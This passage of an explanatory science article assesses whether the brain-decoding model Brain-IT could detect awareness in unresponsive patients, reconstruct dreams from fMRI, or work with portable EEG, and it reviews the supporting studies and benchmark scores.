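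A detailed reconstruction might therefore be better evidence of awareness than one that is barely better than chance. But nobody has tested Brain-IT on pictures that people were shown but did not consciously see, so doctors have no threshold score for inferring awareness.

In a study of 17 critically ill patients, fMRI found preserved responses to sound in 15, but evidence of language comprehension in only five and command following in only one. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that researchers classify patients who process language without evidence of conscious processing separately from those with cognitive motor dissociation. Similarly, a good reconstruction would show that a patient's brain processes images, but not that the patient is conscious of them.

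A rough calculation shows how little a positive result might change a diagnosis. Let p be the share of patients who are aware, a the share of aware patients who pass a test, and u the share of unaware patients who pass it. The probability that a patient who passes is aware is

P = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·u)

Suppose one patient in four is aware. The table uses Bodien and colleagues' 38% detection rate for command following; the other pass rates are assumptions.

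| Test | Aware patients who pass | Unaware patients who pass | Chance of awareness after a pass | Chance of awareness after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command following | 38% | 5% | 72% | 18% |
| Picture reconstruction | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |

In this example, reconstruction detects more of the aware patients, but a patient who passes the test is only 33% likely to be aware, up from 25% beforehand. Nobody has measured the most important number, which is how many unaware patients would pass.

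### Why a failure would be ambiguous

A failed reconstruction could have many causes besides a lack of awareness:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The patient cannot see | Eye examination; response to a flashing checkerboard |
| The eyes close or wander | Camera in the scanner |
| Sedation or sleep | Drug records, EEG, a repeat session |
| Head movement | The scanner's own motion estimates |
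| Damage to the visual cortex | Structural MRI |
| Failed calibration | Responses to repeated pictures |
| No awareness | No independent check |

Several of these often occur together. A patient may be sedated to keep them still, and the sedative may also weaken the brain's response. *Multimodal Assessment of Consciousness with Brain-Computer Interfaces and Artificial Intelligence* describes signals of covert command following as variable and fragile across repeated tests. This variability is a bigger problem for Brain-IT because the patient has to be alert both during calibration, when the model learns their responses, and when it is tested on new ones. A patient who was drowsy during calibration could fail the test even if they were fully awake for it.

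### Fitting an injured brain

Brain-IT learned its 128 clusters from eight healthy people. The clusters group voxels by function rather than anatomy, so swelling or surgery that shifts tissue would not necessarily put a voxel in the wrong cluster.

Brain-IT can work with missing voxels. For each training example, Beliy and colleagues drew 15,000 voxels at random from a person's 40,000. They could draw the same voxel more than once, so a typical sample contained about 12,500 different voxels, less than a third of the total. But random gaps leave some voxels in nearly every cluster, whereas a stroke can destroy most of one cluster and leave neighboring clusters intact. The transformer would then receive combinations of tokens unlike any in its training data.

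Damaged tissue that survives may be harder to handle than missing tissue. Brain-IT assigns every voxel to a cluster, including voxels that produce mostly noise. Injury can also alter how blood vessels respond to active neurons, so the standard estimate of a voxel's response may be wrong. Researchers could study part of this problem without scanning patients by deleting voxels from the NSD recordings in the shape of real injuries and measuring how Brain-IT's accuracy falls. Studying the effects of altered blood flow would require recordings from patients.

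Some patients cannot have an MRI scan. The centers in Bodien and colleagues' study did not scan people who could not lie flat or had implants containing magnetic metal. Brain surgery often leaves clips, plates or drains, and manufacturers have approved fewer implants for 7 tesla than for 1.5 or 3. Patients who need a ventilator or continuous monitoring also need equipment that is safe to use beside the magnet. Patients would rarely be good candidates for a 7-tesla scan in the first days after an injury, when decisions about life support are often most urgent.

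A 3-tesla scanner would be more realistic than a 7-tesla one. Using MindEye2 with a single showing of each picture, Iyer and colleagues identified the right picture among 50 candidates 76% of the time at 3 tesla and 78% at 7 tesla. Pixel correlation, which reflects how well the layout is reproduced, fell more, from 0.228 at 7 tesla to 0.101 at 3 tesla. The two results came from different people, both healthy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scanner. Brain-IT's developers would need to show that their model also works at 3 tesla.

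### Why a passive test is attractive

Brain-IT's main advantage for these patients is that they would not need to understand instructions. A stroke can destroy a person's ability to understand language but leave them aware of their surroundings, and any test that uses spoken commands would miss that awareness. Other patients may understand the command but forget it before the task is over. A test that only requires looking could produce a result in some of these patients.

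Doctors could also use Brain-IT to check whether a patient can see, even if it gave no information about awareness. Part of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised depends on sight, so a blind patient may get a misleadingly low score. Doctors could interpret that score better if they knew that visual signals were not reaching the visual cortex. A flashing checkerboard would provide some of this information in minutes, so Brain-IT would have to show something more, such as whether the patient can still distinguish faces from objects.

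Other passive tests are more closely tied to awareness. In 2014, Naci and colleagues scanned healthy people as they watched a short Alfred Hitchcock film in which a boy plays with a loaded gun. Activity in the frontal and parietal areas rose and fell similarly across viewers, and followed how demanding and suspenseful the plot was. The researchers then showed the film to two unresponsive patients. One, who had been unresponsive for 16 years, had activity much like that of the healthy viewers, which suggests that he was following the story.

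Following a plot requires connecting events over several minutes, which is harder to explain as an automatic response than recognizing a photograph. But the result comes from one patient, and it depends on the assumption that similar brain activity means a similar experience. Brain-IT could not be used unmodified to repeat the analysis, because its input comes mostly from visual areas and has no time axis.

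Another passive test uses speech and EEG. Researchers played streams of one-syllable words to 28 patients who did not obey commands after traumatic brain injuries. The words formed phrases and sentences, and in healthy people EEG follows the rhythm of those phrases only when the listener consciously understands them. Nobody has shown that Brain-IT's accuracy similarly depends on whether a healthy viewer consciously sees the picture.

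Researchers could turn Brain-IT into an active test by showing the patient a face overlaid on a house and asking them to concentrate on one. But this test would exclude patients who cannot understand language, and a simple classifier could do the same job, as it could for fully paralyzed patients.

### Testing its added value

A useful study would start with healthy volunteers. After an hour of ordinary calibration, researchers would briefly flash new pictures, following some with a masking image that prevents the volunteer from seeing them. If Brain-IT identified the masked pictures nearly as well as the visible ones, a good reconstruction would be poor evidence of awareness. If its accuracy fell to chance whenever volunteers reported seeing nothing, the case for testing patients would be stronger.

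The patient study would need both people who are clearly aware and people with no visible response. *Advancing EEG based assessment of consciousness and cognition* provides a model. Its 44 participants included 11 people with locked-in syndrome, 14 in the vegetative state and 17 in a minimally conscious state. A failure in a locked-in patient who could see would count as a miss.

With consent from someone legally authorized to give it, each patient would have several bedside examinations, command-following tests with fMRI and EEG, a film-viewing scan and a Brain-IT session with eye tracking. No independent measure of awareness exists to compare the results with, a problem that *Covert Consciousness* (2025) addresses in its proposals for validating these tests. The best available substitute is whether a patient communicates later. The treating doctors should not see the Brain-IT results, because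 using them to decide on life support would influence the outcome the test is supposed to predict.

The analysis should also measure how similarly each voxel responds when a picture is shown again. Iyer and colleagues use this much simpler measure to select voxels, and it can be calculated from the same scans without an image generator. If it predicted recovery as well as Brain-IT's scores did, reconstructing the images would add nothing to the prediction.

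A study would need about 32 patients in each of two equal groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Columbia's 2019 study, 44% against 14%. Detecting a smaller difference would take more patients. The most informative comparison would be among patients who fail every command test. If those whose pictures Brain-IT can reconstruct regain communication more often than the rest, even after researchers account for the cause of injury and the simpler measure, the model would give doctors information that the existing tests don't.

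## Decoding dreams

Irani described the main technical obstacle in the statement that Cailianshe quoted. She said that video, such as the pictures in a dream, is especially hard to decode. The pictures change dozens of times a second, while each fMRI scan takes about two seconds.

Each scan takes two seconds, long enough for 50 frames of film at the common rate of 25 frames a second. Brain-IT turns one set of voxel responses into one picture, so that picture would have to represent all 50. Neighboring frames are usually almost identical, so one picture can stand in for many of them, but the decoder loses whatever happens within the two seconds, such as a gesture or a ball in flight.

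### The blood is slower than the scanner

The blood-oxygen response is a bigger problem than the scan time. Because it takes about 15 seconds to rise and settle, each scan mixes traces of roughly the last 375 frames. In simplified form, the scanner measures

y(t) = Σ h(τ) · x(t − τ)

where x is the brain activity at each moment and h(τ) is the weight that activity from τ seconds ago still has.

Suppose a dream alternates between a beach and a kitchen, and a voxel responds only to the beach. The table shows how much of the rise and fall in that voxel's activity would remain in the blood signal. The values are for gradual changes between the scenes and a standard curve for h that peaks at five seconds.

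| Time in each scene | Share of the rise and fall that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75% |
| 5 seconds | 37% |
| 2 seconds | 2% |
| 1 second | Under 0.1% |

A scanner that takes two seconds per scan could just keep up with scenes that last two seconds each, but the blood-flow response it measures smooths away almost all of the difference between them. So a faster scanner would help very little.

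fMRI captures slowly changing content much better than fast events. If the dreamer stays on the beach for 20 seconds, the voxels that respond to beaches have time to build up a clear signal, even though individual waves can't be distinguished. Some fast events also produce a slow signal. Brain areas that respond to motion stay active for as long as something keeps moving, so a decoder might detect that people were running but not when they took each step. fMRI is therefore better suited to identifying where a dream took place and who was in it than to replaying it.

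### Films watched by people who are awake

Irani's lab wants to decode video before attempting dreams. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reconstructed film clips from fMRI before diffusion models existed. In their study, described in Science News' *The mind's eye revealed*, three people watched clips in a scanner, and a program searched about 5,000 hours of YouTube video for footage that matched their brain activity. The program then averaged the 100 closest one-second matches into a blurry film.

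The program avoided the frame-rate problem by choosing whole seconds of film. All the smooth movement in the result came from YouTube, and the scan determined only which clips to use. A modern video generator can supply the movement in the same way, with a more convincing result. To test whether a decoder has recovered any movement, researchers could compare its output with the true clip and with the same clip played backward. Both contain the same objects and colors, so the output of a decoder that recovered only the scene would be closer to the true clip just 50% of the time.

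Horikawa's mind captioning avoids part of this problem by producing sentences. "A man jumps into a lake" describes an event without specifying the man's position in every frame, so decoding it requires less from a slow signal than decoding a film does.

When someone watches a film while awake, researchers have the film and know exactly when each frame appeared. They have no such record of a dream, so success with waking viewers would still leave researchers far from decoding dreams.

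### Object categories just after falling asleep

The best evidence that fMRI can detect what someone is dreaming about comes from *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (Horikawa, Tamaki et al., 2013). Three people slept in a scanner while wearing EEG electrodes. When the EEG showed a pattern associated with dreaming, the researchers woke the sleeper, asked what he had just seen and let him go back to sleep. They repeated this until each person had given at least 200 reports with visual content.

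The researchers chose the first minutes of sleep because waiting for rapid eye movement (REM) sleep every time would have yielded very few reports. The most vivid dreams tend to occur in REM sleep, but it usually begins about 90 minutes after a person falls asleep. According to Horikawa and Kamitani's Japanese summary of the study, dreams at sleep onset resemble REM dreams, but confirming that the method works in REM sleep would require repeating the analysis there. The scanner is so loud that the volunteers first practiced sleeping in a mock-up.

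Even with this shortcut, collecting data was slow. Popular Science's *Scientists Can Pluck Images Out Of Your Dreams* describes three-hour sessions over ten days, which works out to about one usable report every nine minutes. The volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who only had to look at photographs, provided roughly 750 responses an hour.

To make the reports comparable, the researchers extracted the nouns and grouped them with a lexical database. "Boy" and "man" both became "male," for example, and buses counted as cars. This gave about 20 common categories per person and 60 in total. While the same people were awake, the researchers showed them web pictures from those categories and trained classifiers on their brain scans. They then applied the classifiers to scans from the last nine seconds before each awakening.

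In the main test, a classifier chose which of two categories had appeared in the dream, so guessing would score 50%. Science News' *Dream contents deciphered by computer* gives the average accuracy as 70%, while Popular Science and Windt's *Reporting dream experience* (2013) give about 60%. The higher figure may cover only the pairs that the classifiers could reliably tell apart. The Japanese summary reports significant results for 137 of 405 pairs, compared with the 20 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

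In a second test, the decoder had to detect whether each category was present at all. It succeeded for 18 of the 60 categories, compared with about three expected by luck. Both results are well above chance, but the method still failed for most categories and most pairs.

Scientific American's *Scientists Read Dreams* quotes a more impressive figure from a conference report that preceded the paper. The team could reportedly predict whether a man was in the dream with 75–80% accuracy. That is hard to interpret without knowing how often men appeared. If they were in three quarters of the dreams, always answering "yes" would be 75% accurate.

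Differences between brain areas make the findings more credible. Higher visual areas gave the best results. Activity in an area that responds to faces was better for detecting people, and activity in one that responds to places was better for detecting streets and buildings. Scores for the reported categories were also highest in the last 15 seconds before waking, as expected if the sleepers were describing their most recent experience.

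Related categories that the sleeper had not mentioned also scored high. Horikawa and Kamitani suggest that the unmentioned items may have been in the dream but gone unreported. Alternatively, the classifiers may have confused similar categories. The reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

None of this produced a picture of a dream. The team released a video in which stock photographs from each category fade in and out, overlaid according to the decoder's scores. The Japanese summary states that these images do not reproduce the shapes or colors in the dream. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, notes that the method could detect a car, for example, but not its make or model.

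### Predicting features of dreamed objects

A follow-up study, *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2017), comes closer to what Brain-IT does. It reanalyzed the recordings of two of the three sleepers. Its decoder predicted the features that an object-recognition network would compute from a picture, rather than choosing from a fixed list of categories. The decoder learned from scans of the same two men looking at 1,200 photographs while awake.

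The researchers averaged all the scans that preceded reports of the same category, such as every dream with a car in it. They compared the predicted features with the typical features of that category and of a wrong one, drawn from more than 15,000 candidates. For most layers of the network, the right category was the closer match more often than chance. Scans from individual awakenings also contained some information, but accuracy was lower.

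This removed one limitation of the 2013 study, because researchers no longer had to know in advance what people would dream about to build a decoder. But it provided no evidence about fine visual detail. The researchers had no image of any dream, so they compared their predictions with averages over many pictures of a category, which contain very little information about where a particular car stood or what color it was. They concluded that their analysis was insensitive to such details, so the dreaming brain might still represent them.

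Researchers could use the same recordings for a first test of Brain-IT on dreams, without anyone having to sleep in a scanner again. They could calibrate the model on the two men's waking scans, about three hours each, and then run it on the sleep recordings from the roughly 400 awakenings with a visual report.

To decode dreams with Brain-IT, researchers would first need a substitute for the picture's start time, because a dream has no recorded start. Horikawa and Kamitani averaged the last nine seconds before waking and measured the change from a calmer period 60 to 90 seconds earlier. This is a reasonable substitute, but it is unlike anything in Brain-IT's training data. The dream recordings are also coarser, with fewer than 5,000 visual voxels per person compared with Brain-IT's 40,000, and each voxel is more than four times as large.

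Brain-IT's semantic branch would have a better chance of decoding dreams than its structural branch, since the sleep studies found information in the higher visual areas. The structural branch relies more on early visual areas, where the evidence from dreams is weak. One sleeper quoted by Science News described about three people in "some sort of hall" and said he didn't think there was any color. A good semantic result for this dream might include people and a building, but the generator would still supply the faces, clothes and architecture, and produce them in color.

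### Two attempts to show dreams as pictures

In *Making Your Dreams A Reality*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from brain scans of sleeping people. They trained an image decoder called NeuroPictor on the Natural Scenes Dataset and applied it, without any training on sleep data, to three people who slept in a 3-tesla scanner for 40 to 70 minutes at a time. A language model then turned descriptions of the pictures into a story, and the researchers combined the pictures and story into a narrated video with music.

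The participants clearly recalled five dreams, which included snowboarding, people running, and cats. The researchers analyzed three in detail and reported weaker results for the other two. For each of the three, they used CLIP to measure whether pictures generated from the dreamer's sleep matched the dreamer's description better than pictures generated from the other two people's sleep. The dreamer's own pictures matched better on average. The differences were statistically significant for the running people (p = 0.0001) and the cats (p = 0.014), but not for the snowboarding (p = 0.062).

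This is weak evidence that the decoder detected the content of the dreams. Three people's brains differ in many ways besides what they dreamed, and a decoder may make a consistent error for each person. If it tended to produce animals from one person's scans, that person would appear to dream of animals regardless of the actual dream. Scans of the same person during a different dream would have been a much better comparison. The test also treats successive pictures from one sleep session as independent, although the slow blood response makes neighboring scans similar, so the p-values are probably too small. Choosing three dreams out of five also favors a positive result.

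These people may not have been dreaming in the usual sense, either. The sessions were shorter than the 90 minutes it typically takes to reach REM sleep, and the researchers report judging sleep from eyelids and head movements, not from EEG. The participants may have had the brief imagery of sleep onset, as in the Japanese study, or may have just been drowsy.

The story adds further invented material. The researchers told the language model that the pictures came from a dream and asked it for natural transitions between them, so it would have written a coherent dream even from 20 unrelated photographs.

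The *Dream2Image* dataset (Bellec, 2025) contains 129 dream reports from 38 people, each with an EEG recording of up to the last two minutes before waking and a picture of the dream. The image generator DALL-E 3 made the pictures from the written reports, without using the EEG recordings. Software scored how well each picture matched its report, then revised the prompt and generated new pictures until the match was good enough.

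A close match between picture and report therefore provides no information about the EEG. The dataset could still help researchers look for links between brain activity and the words in a report. But a decoder trained to reproduce the pictures would also have to learn details that DALL-E 3 added, such as furniture the dreamer never described, so matching the pictures would not mean it had recovered what the dreamer saw.

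### A vague report and a vivid picture

Any claim to have reconstructed a dream depends on what the dreamer remembers. With waking imagery, researchers at least know what they asked the person to imagine, which can substitute for the true picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* classifies dreams as having no such substitute.

People often can't recall a dream. In *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams*, a 2022 study, 48 people gave 469 reports after being woken or in the morning, and in a fifth of those reports they recalled nothing. Others know that they dreamed but can't say what about. People who do recall a dream can't say exactly when it happened or how long it lasted, as *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* points out, so a decoder might be working from the wrong 15 seconds.

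Windt, a philosopher, argues that researchers should nevertheless trust reports given immediately after waking. The simplest explanation for a vivid report is that the person had the experience, and this also fits the similarities between brain activity in dreams and in waking life. She accepts that reports depend heavily on how researchers ask questions. In one study, people reported ten times as many emotions when asked about them line by line. For visual details, she suggests having dreamers compare what they saw with photographs of varying brightness, clarity and color. This would be especially useful for testing Brain-IT, because its pictures always have definite colors.

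Trustworthy reports can still be too vague to test a picture. Suppose a sleeper says, "I was outside and there were some people." If 40% of a decoder's pictures would fit that description whatever scan it received, the chance that at least one of ten pictures fits is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4%

A whole night offers far more opportunities for a coincidental match. At one picture for every three or four seconds of sleep, a session like those of Fu and colleagues would yield between 600 and 1,400 pictures. Someone who has read the dream report can almost always find a few that seem to show the dream, and their realism makes the match more persuasive. The dreamer is not a neutral judge either, because seeing a vivid picture may change what he or she remembers.

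Blind matching would guard against this. Before anyone reads the reports, the researchers choose which seconds of each scan to use and generate one picture from them. Raters who know nothing about the dream then pick the report that best matches the picture from a set of ten, the true one and nine others from the same person. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Over 40 awakenings, it would give four correct matches on average, and eight or more only about 4% of the time.

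A vague report has no advantage in this test, because it fits the wrong pictures as well as the right one. Taking all the reports from one person also removes the weakness in Fu and colleagues' comparison. If the decoder produces cats for every dream that person has, raters can't use the cats to choose between the reports. The researchers would need to delete remarks about the time of night or the scanner, which could reveal the correct match.

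### Dreamers who can answer

Lucid dreamers could reduce some of these problems. They know they are dreaming, and some can signal to researchers, usually by moving their eyes. Bellec's dataset includes recordings from a 2021 study by Konkoly and colleagues in which experimenters and dreamers communicated in real time during REM sleep. In principle, a researcher could ask a dreamer whether they see a person and compare the answer with what a decoder detected at that moment, instead of relying on the dreamer's memory after waking.

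A signal would also give Brain-IT a start time. Before falling asleep, the dreamer could be randomly assigned to look for either a face or a building and agree to signal on finding it. The raters would not know which had been assigned. This would test whether a decoder can tell the two apart, without depending on how anyone words a report.

This would be very difficult. The dreamer would have to reach REM sleep in a loud scanner, become lucid and stay asleep while communicating. Moving the eyes changes activity in the visual areas, and a spoken question may change the dream. Windt also doubts that findings from lucid dreams apply to ordinary ones, in which people have much less control over their attention and thoughts.

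Influencing what ordinary sleepers dream about may be more practical. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, a 2026 pilot study, suggests that a theme introduced as people fall asleep can carry over into their later REM dreams. If researchers assigned the themes at random, they would know something about a dream's likely content before the sleeper reported it. They would need to show that the decoder was detecting the dream and not a lingering waking thought about the theme, for instance by checking whether it did better on nights when the theme appeared in the sleeper's report.

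## Replacing the scanner with portable EEG

Most of the uses proposed for Brain-IT would be more practical without a scanner. Doctors already use EEG at the bedside to look for covert consciousness, and people can wear the electrodes while they sleep. An EEG device costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and an MRI scanner costs millions, according to Nautilus' *Using Brain Waves to Translate Thoughts into Pictures* (2026). The hourly cost of recording differs less. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from Meta, estimates $263 for EEG, $935 for a 3-tesla scanner and $1,093 for a 7-tesla one.

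### What the electrodes pick up

An EEG electrode measures tiny voltage changes on the scalp caused by electrical currents in the cortex. These changes are large enough to measure only when many thousands of neighboring neurons are active together. The skull conducts electricity poorly and blurs the voltages, so each electrode records a mixture of activity from several centimeters of cortex. Two patches of visual cortex a centimeter apart affect the same electrodes in almost the same proportions.

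In simplified form, the electrodes record

x = L s + noise

where s lists the activity at every place in the cortex and L describes how strongly each place affects each electrode. With a research-grade cap, x contains about 63 numbers at each moment. To match Brain-IT's input, s would need about 40,000. Countless patterns of brain activity therefore produce the same recording, and a decoder can only guess which of them is most likely from what it learned in training.

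EEG measures electrical activity directly, so it avoids the delay in the blood response that fMRI measures. Banville and colleagues found that picture decoding from EEG was most accurate 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared and fell to chance by about 750 milliseconds. With fMRI, accuracy peaked after about five seconds. EEG could track a dream whose scenes change every second, although it would record little about what was in each scene.

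EEG's fine timing does not make up for its lack of spatial detail. One second of EEG from 63 electrodes, at 250 samples per second, contains 15,750 numbers, about two fifths as many as Brain-IT receives for each picture. But neighboring electrodes and successive samples record much the same signal, so the recording contains far fewer independent measurements.

### Which parts of Brain-IT could carry over

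Gubailovsky named nobody who was adapting Brain-IT to EEG, but some parts of Beliy and colleagues' design would work with either kind of recording.

The image generator would be the easiest part to reuse. It receives image features and no brain data, so it would not need modification to accept features predicted from EEG. The transformer would need retraining, but its design does not depend on voxels because it works on the 128 tokens that summarize them.

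The shared clusters depend on each voxel having a fairly specific role, such as responding to food or to edges in one part of the scene. An electrode picks up signals from many voxels with different roles at once, so clustering electrodes by similarity would mostly group those that sit close together.

Zou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *SENSA*, use something that could take the clusters' place. Their encoder builds each EEG response from 64 patterns that all people share:

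response = Σ z_j · B_j

Each pattern B_j describes how a signal is distributed across the electrodes and how it changes over time, and the picture determines the weights z_j. Another network then refines the result. To adapt the encoder to a new person, Zou and colleagues adjust how the electrodes mix, when each pattern occurs and how strong it is. They also fit a correction for the remaining errors. An EEG version of Brain-IT could use patterns like these as its tokens.

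If an EEG version of Brain-IT learned 512 numbers for each of 63 electrodes, calibration would have to learn about 32,000 values, instead of the 20 million needed for Brain-IT's voxels. However, the values learned for each electrode might not stay valid from one session to the next, because an EEG cap sits slightly differently each time someone puts it on. With brain scans, software can align two sessions so that a voxel covers nearly the same tissue in both.

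Brain-IT's encoder also has EEG counterparts. The best known is *Concept2Brain*, an openly available model that predicts a person's EEG response to a picture or text. It summarizes the content with CLIP, then translates the summary into a compressed description of the EEG response. Its developers report that the synthetic responses closely resemble those recorded from people viewing natural scenes.

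Predicted EEG can easily resemble real EEG, because much of the response is the same for every picture. In recordings from ten people, Zou and colleagues found that always predicting the average response gave a correlation of 0.660 with the real recordings. Concept2Brain, which they retrained on the same data, scored 0.618. When they subtracted the average response, leaving only the differences between pictures, Concept2Brain scored 0.062 and their own encoder scored 0.214.

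Those figures come from the developers of a competing model, and Concept2Brain's original purpose was to capture emotional and semantic content. Still, the test shows that a useful encoder must predict different EEG for different pictures, because a decoder would learn very little from synthetic EEG that is nearly identical for a panda and a pizza. Zou and colleagues report that their encoder's predictions improved the decoding of real EEG. After calibration on a new person's responses to 400 pictures, the encoder scored 0.109 for picture differences, compared with 0.300 for the same procedure on the Natural Scenes Dataset.

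### Picking the right picture out of 200

Researchers usually test EEG decoders on THINGS-EEG2, a public dataset that Gifford and colleagues published in 2022. Ten people viewed photographs of objects, each shown for a tenth of a second and followed by a blank screen for another tenth. The training set has 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object, and each person saw every photograph four times. The test set has one photograph of each of 200 other kinds of object, and each person saw each one 80 times.

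In the standard test, the decoder ranks the 200 test photographs by how well they match a recording. The main score is how often it ranks the right one first, and guessing would score 0.5%.

Accuracy has risen quickly. Two decoders from 2025, UBP and NeuroCLIP, scored 50.9% and 63.2% when trained and tested on the same person. *Subject-Aware Multi-Granularity Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval* (Jiang, She et al., 2026) reported 91.3% in April 2026, and *CORTIVA* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reported 73.5% that August. The highest score within one person is 92.4%, from *Complementarity-Driven Dual-Teacher Hierarchical Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026). *Structured Visual Target Learning for Cross-Subject EEG-to-Image Retrieval* (Yadav, Lotey et al., 2026) focused on people whose recordings the decoder had never seen.

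| Decoder | Date | Tested on the person it was trained on | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBP | 2025 | 50.9% | 12.4% |
| NeuroCLIP | 2025 | 63.2% | 17.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | April 2026 | 91.3% | 34.4% |
| Wang and Chen | August 2026 | 73.5% | 26.5%, after training on some of that person's data |
| Yadav and colleagues | September 2026 | Not reported | 35.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | November 2026 | 92.4% | 25.6% |

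Wu and colleagues claim to beat the previous best by 12.4 percentage points, but their comparison omits Jiang and colleagues' result, which they beat by about one point. Jiang and colleagues' score for new people is also somewhat uncertain, because Yadav and colleagues got 29.6% when they reran the method.

Yadav and colleagues raised their score for new people from 35.3% to 48.1% by aligning each person's recordings with the pictures. The alignment doesn't require knowing which recording belongs to which picture, but it needs the person's responses to the whole test set before the method can match any of them to a picture. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work in real time.

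These scores measure recognition from a list, not reconstruction. The 200 test photographs show 200 different kinds of object, so a decoder that recovered only "panda" would pick the right photograph without any information about where the panda was or what it was doing. A decoder could also succeed by recovering the right colors and textures, without identifying the object as a panda.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that much of their decoder's accuracy comes from the pictures' appearance. They trained the decoder to predict one kind of image feature at a time. With features from the early and middle layers of DINOv2, which reflect color, brightness and edges, it scored 88.7%. With CLIP features, which mainly reflect what a picture is about, it scored 80.6%, even though they had added blurred copies of each picture to bring in more of its colors. With features from the final layer of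 DINOv2, it scored only 20.4%.

Decoders that rely on a picture's appearance are a poor match for imagined pictures and dreams, in which the subject comes through better than the appearance. EEG decoding also works best a tenth of a second after a picture appears, which suggests that it relies on the burst of activity that a sudden image sends from the eyes into the visual cortex. Yadav and colleagues' decoder uses only the first quarter of a second. Imagining a panda produces no such burst, so high scores on THINGS-EEG2 are weak evidence that the same decoders would work on imagery.

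### Eighty viewings and a single dream

All the scores in the table come from recordings averaged over up to 80 viewings of each test picture. Iyer and colleagues note that EEG and MEG studies of this kind rely on 12 to 80 viewings, whereas their fMRI system uses one.

If the noise in separate viewings is independent, then after n viewings

average = response + noise/√n

Averaging 80 viewings reduces the noise to about a ninth. A dream or a passing thought happens only once, so a decoder would have to work with about nine times as much noise as in the published tests.

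Wang and Chen measured part of this effect. Their decoder was right 62.7% of the time with one recording session and 73.5% with four. The single session already averages 20 viewings, so the 62.7% doesn't show how accurate the decoder would be on one viewing. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) went down to four viewings, with a weaker decoder and one participant, and the right picture was among the decoder's five best guesses 24.5% of the time. Some researchers now work on this problem directly. *Beyond Trial Averaging* (2026), for example, presents a method designed for a small number of repetitions.

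A patient could easily sit through repeated viewings of pictures on a screen. At five pictures a second, 80 viewings take 16 seconds, about as long as the blood-oxygen response to a single picture.

Asking someone to imagine the same picture 80 times would help much less, because averaging requires the responses to line up in time. A computer can show a picture at the same millisecond on every trial, but nobody can start imagining one that precisely. If the start times vary around the cue with a standard deviation of σ seconds, the share of a brain rhythm of f cycles per second that survives averaging is

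exp(−2π²f²σ²)

If the timing of the brain's response varies by 50 milliseconds between repetitions, averaging them leaves less than 1% of a rhythm of ten cycles per second. With a variation of 200 milliseconds, which seems more realistic for a mental task, only 4% of a slow rhythm of two cycles per second remains. Averaging would remove most of the fast signal that makes EEG attractive. fMRI does not have this problem, because a delay of 200 milliseconds hardly changes a response that lasts 15 seconds.

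### How far EEG lags behind other sensors

Banville and colleagues made the fairest comparison between devices. They trained similar decoders on each of eight public datasets, which covered 84 volunteers in total, and tested them on single viewings without averaging. Their score is the correlation between predicted and true image features, so 1 would be perfect and 0 is chance. The first column of scores is for simple linear decoders trained on similar numbers of pictures.

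| Device | Correlation | Training responses needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.018–0.033 | 4,900–5,000 |
| MEG | 0.057 | 2,300 |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | 0.075–0.126 | 123–522 |
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 0.238 | 57 |

MEG, or magnetoencephalography, measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so MEG gives more spatial detail than EEG and equally fine timing. But a standard MEG machine is large, costs about twice as much per hour and needs a magnetically shielded room.

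A 7-tesla scanner thus did at least seven times as well as EEG from a single viewing. Deep learning narrowed the gap somewhat, roughly doubling the EEG scores but improving the 7-tesla scores by only about a fifth.

EEG compares better when recording time or money is limited. Participants in EEG studies can see five pictures a second, while those in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw one every four seconds. Per hour of recording, THINGS-EEG2 did about as well as MEG and the best of the 3-tesla datasets. Banville and colleagues also estimated that the 7-tesla recordings cost $131,200. Extrapolating to that budget for each method, they predicted a correlation of 0.12 to 0.20 for EEG and 0.12 to 0.17 for 3-tesla fMRI, compared with 0.36 for 7-tesla fMRI. A laboratory that cannot get time on a 7-tesla scanner could reasonably choose EEG.

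They found that more data from the same person steadily improved decoding, but data from additional people helped little. In the largest EEG dataset, going from 24 people to 48 made no significant difference. This is less encouraging for an EEG version of Brain-IT, which needs only an hour of data from a new person because it has learned so much from others. The scores of around 35% on new people show that some knowledge transfers between people in EEG, but far less than a decoder can learn from the person's own recordings.

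A typing experiment from Meta and several European institutions also shows a gap between sensors. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* reports that 35 healthy volunteers typed Spanish sentences while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG or MEG. A model called Brain2Qwerty then decoded the typed text from the recordings, getting 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. A language model or a patient reader can often repair a sentence with 32% of its characters wrong, but at 67% too few characters are correct. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so the result does not show that either sensor can decode sentences that a person only thinks.

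Picture scores can make EEG look better than MEG, even though it is the worse sensor. Wu and colleagues' method scored 92.4% with EEG but 64.4% on a comparable MEG dataset from four other people. The EEG test averages 80 viewings of each picture and the MEG test averages 12, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Two errors that make EEG decoding look better than it is

Some of the most striking early EEG results were wrong because of the order in which participants saw the pictures. In a block design, researchers show all the pictures of one category together, for example every panda in the tenth minute and every pizza in the eleventh. EEG drifts over a session as the gel dries, the electrodes shift and the participant gets tired. A model trained on some of the panda recordings and tested on the others can therefore label them correctly from the drift alone, without detecting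 any response to pandas.

Spampinato and colleagues used such a design in a 2017 study, and many other groups then trained models on their recordings. When later researchers showed the pictures in random order, similar models did little better than chance.

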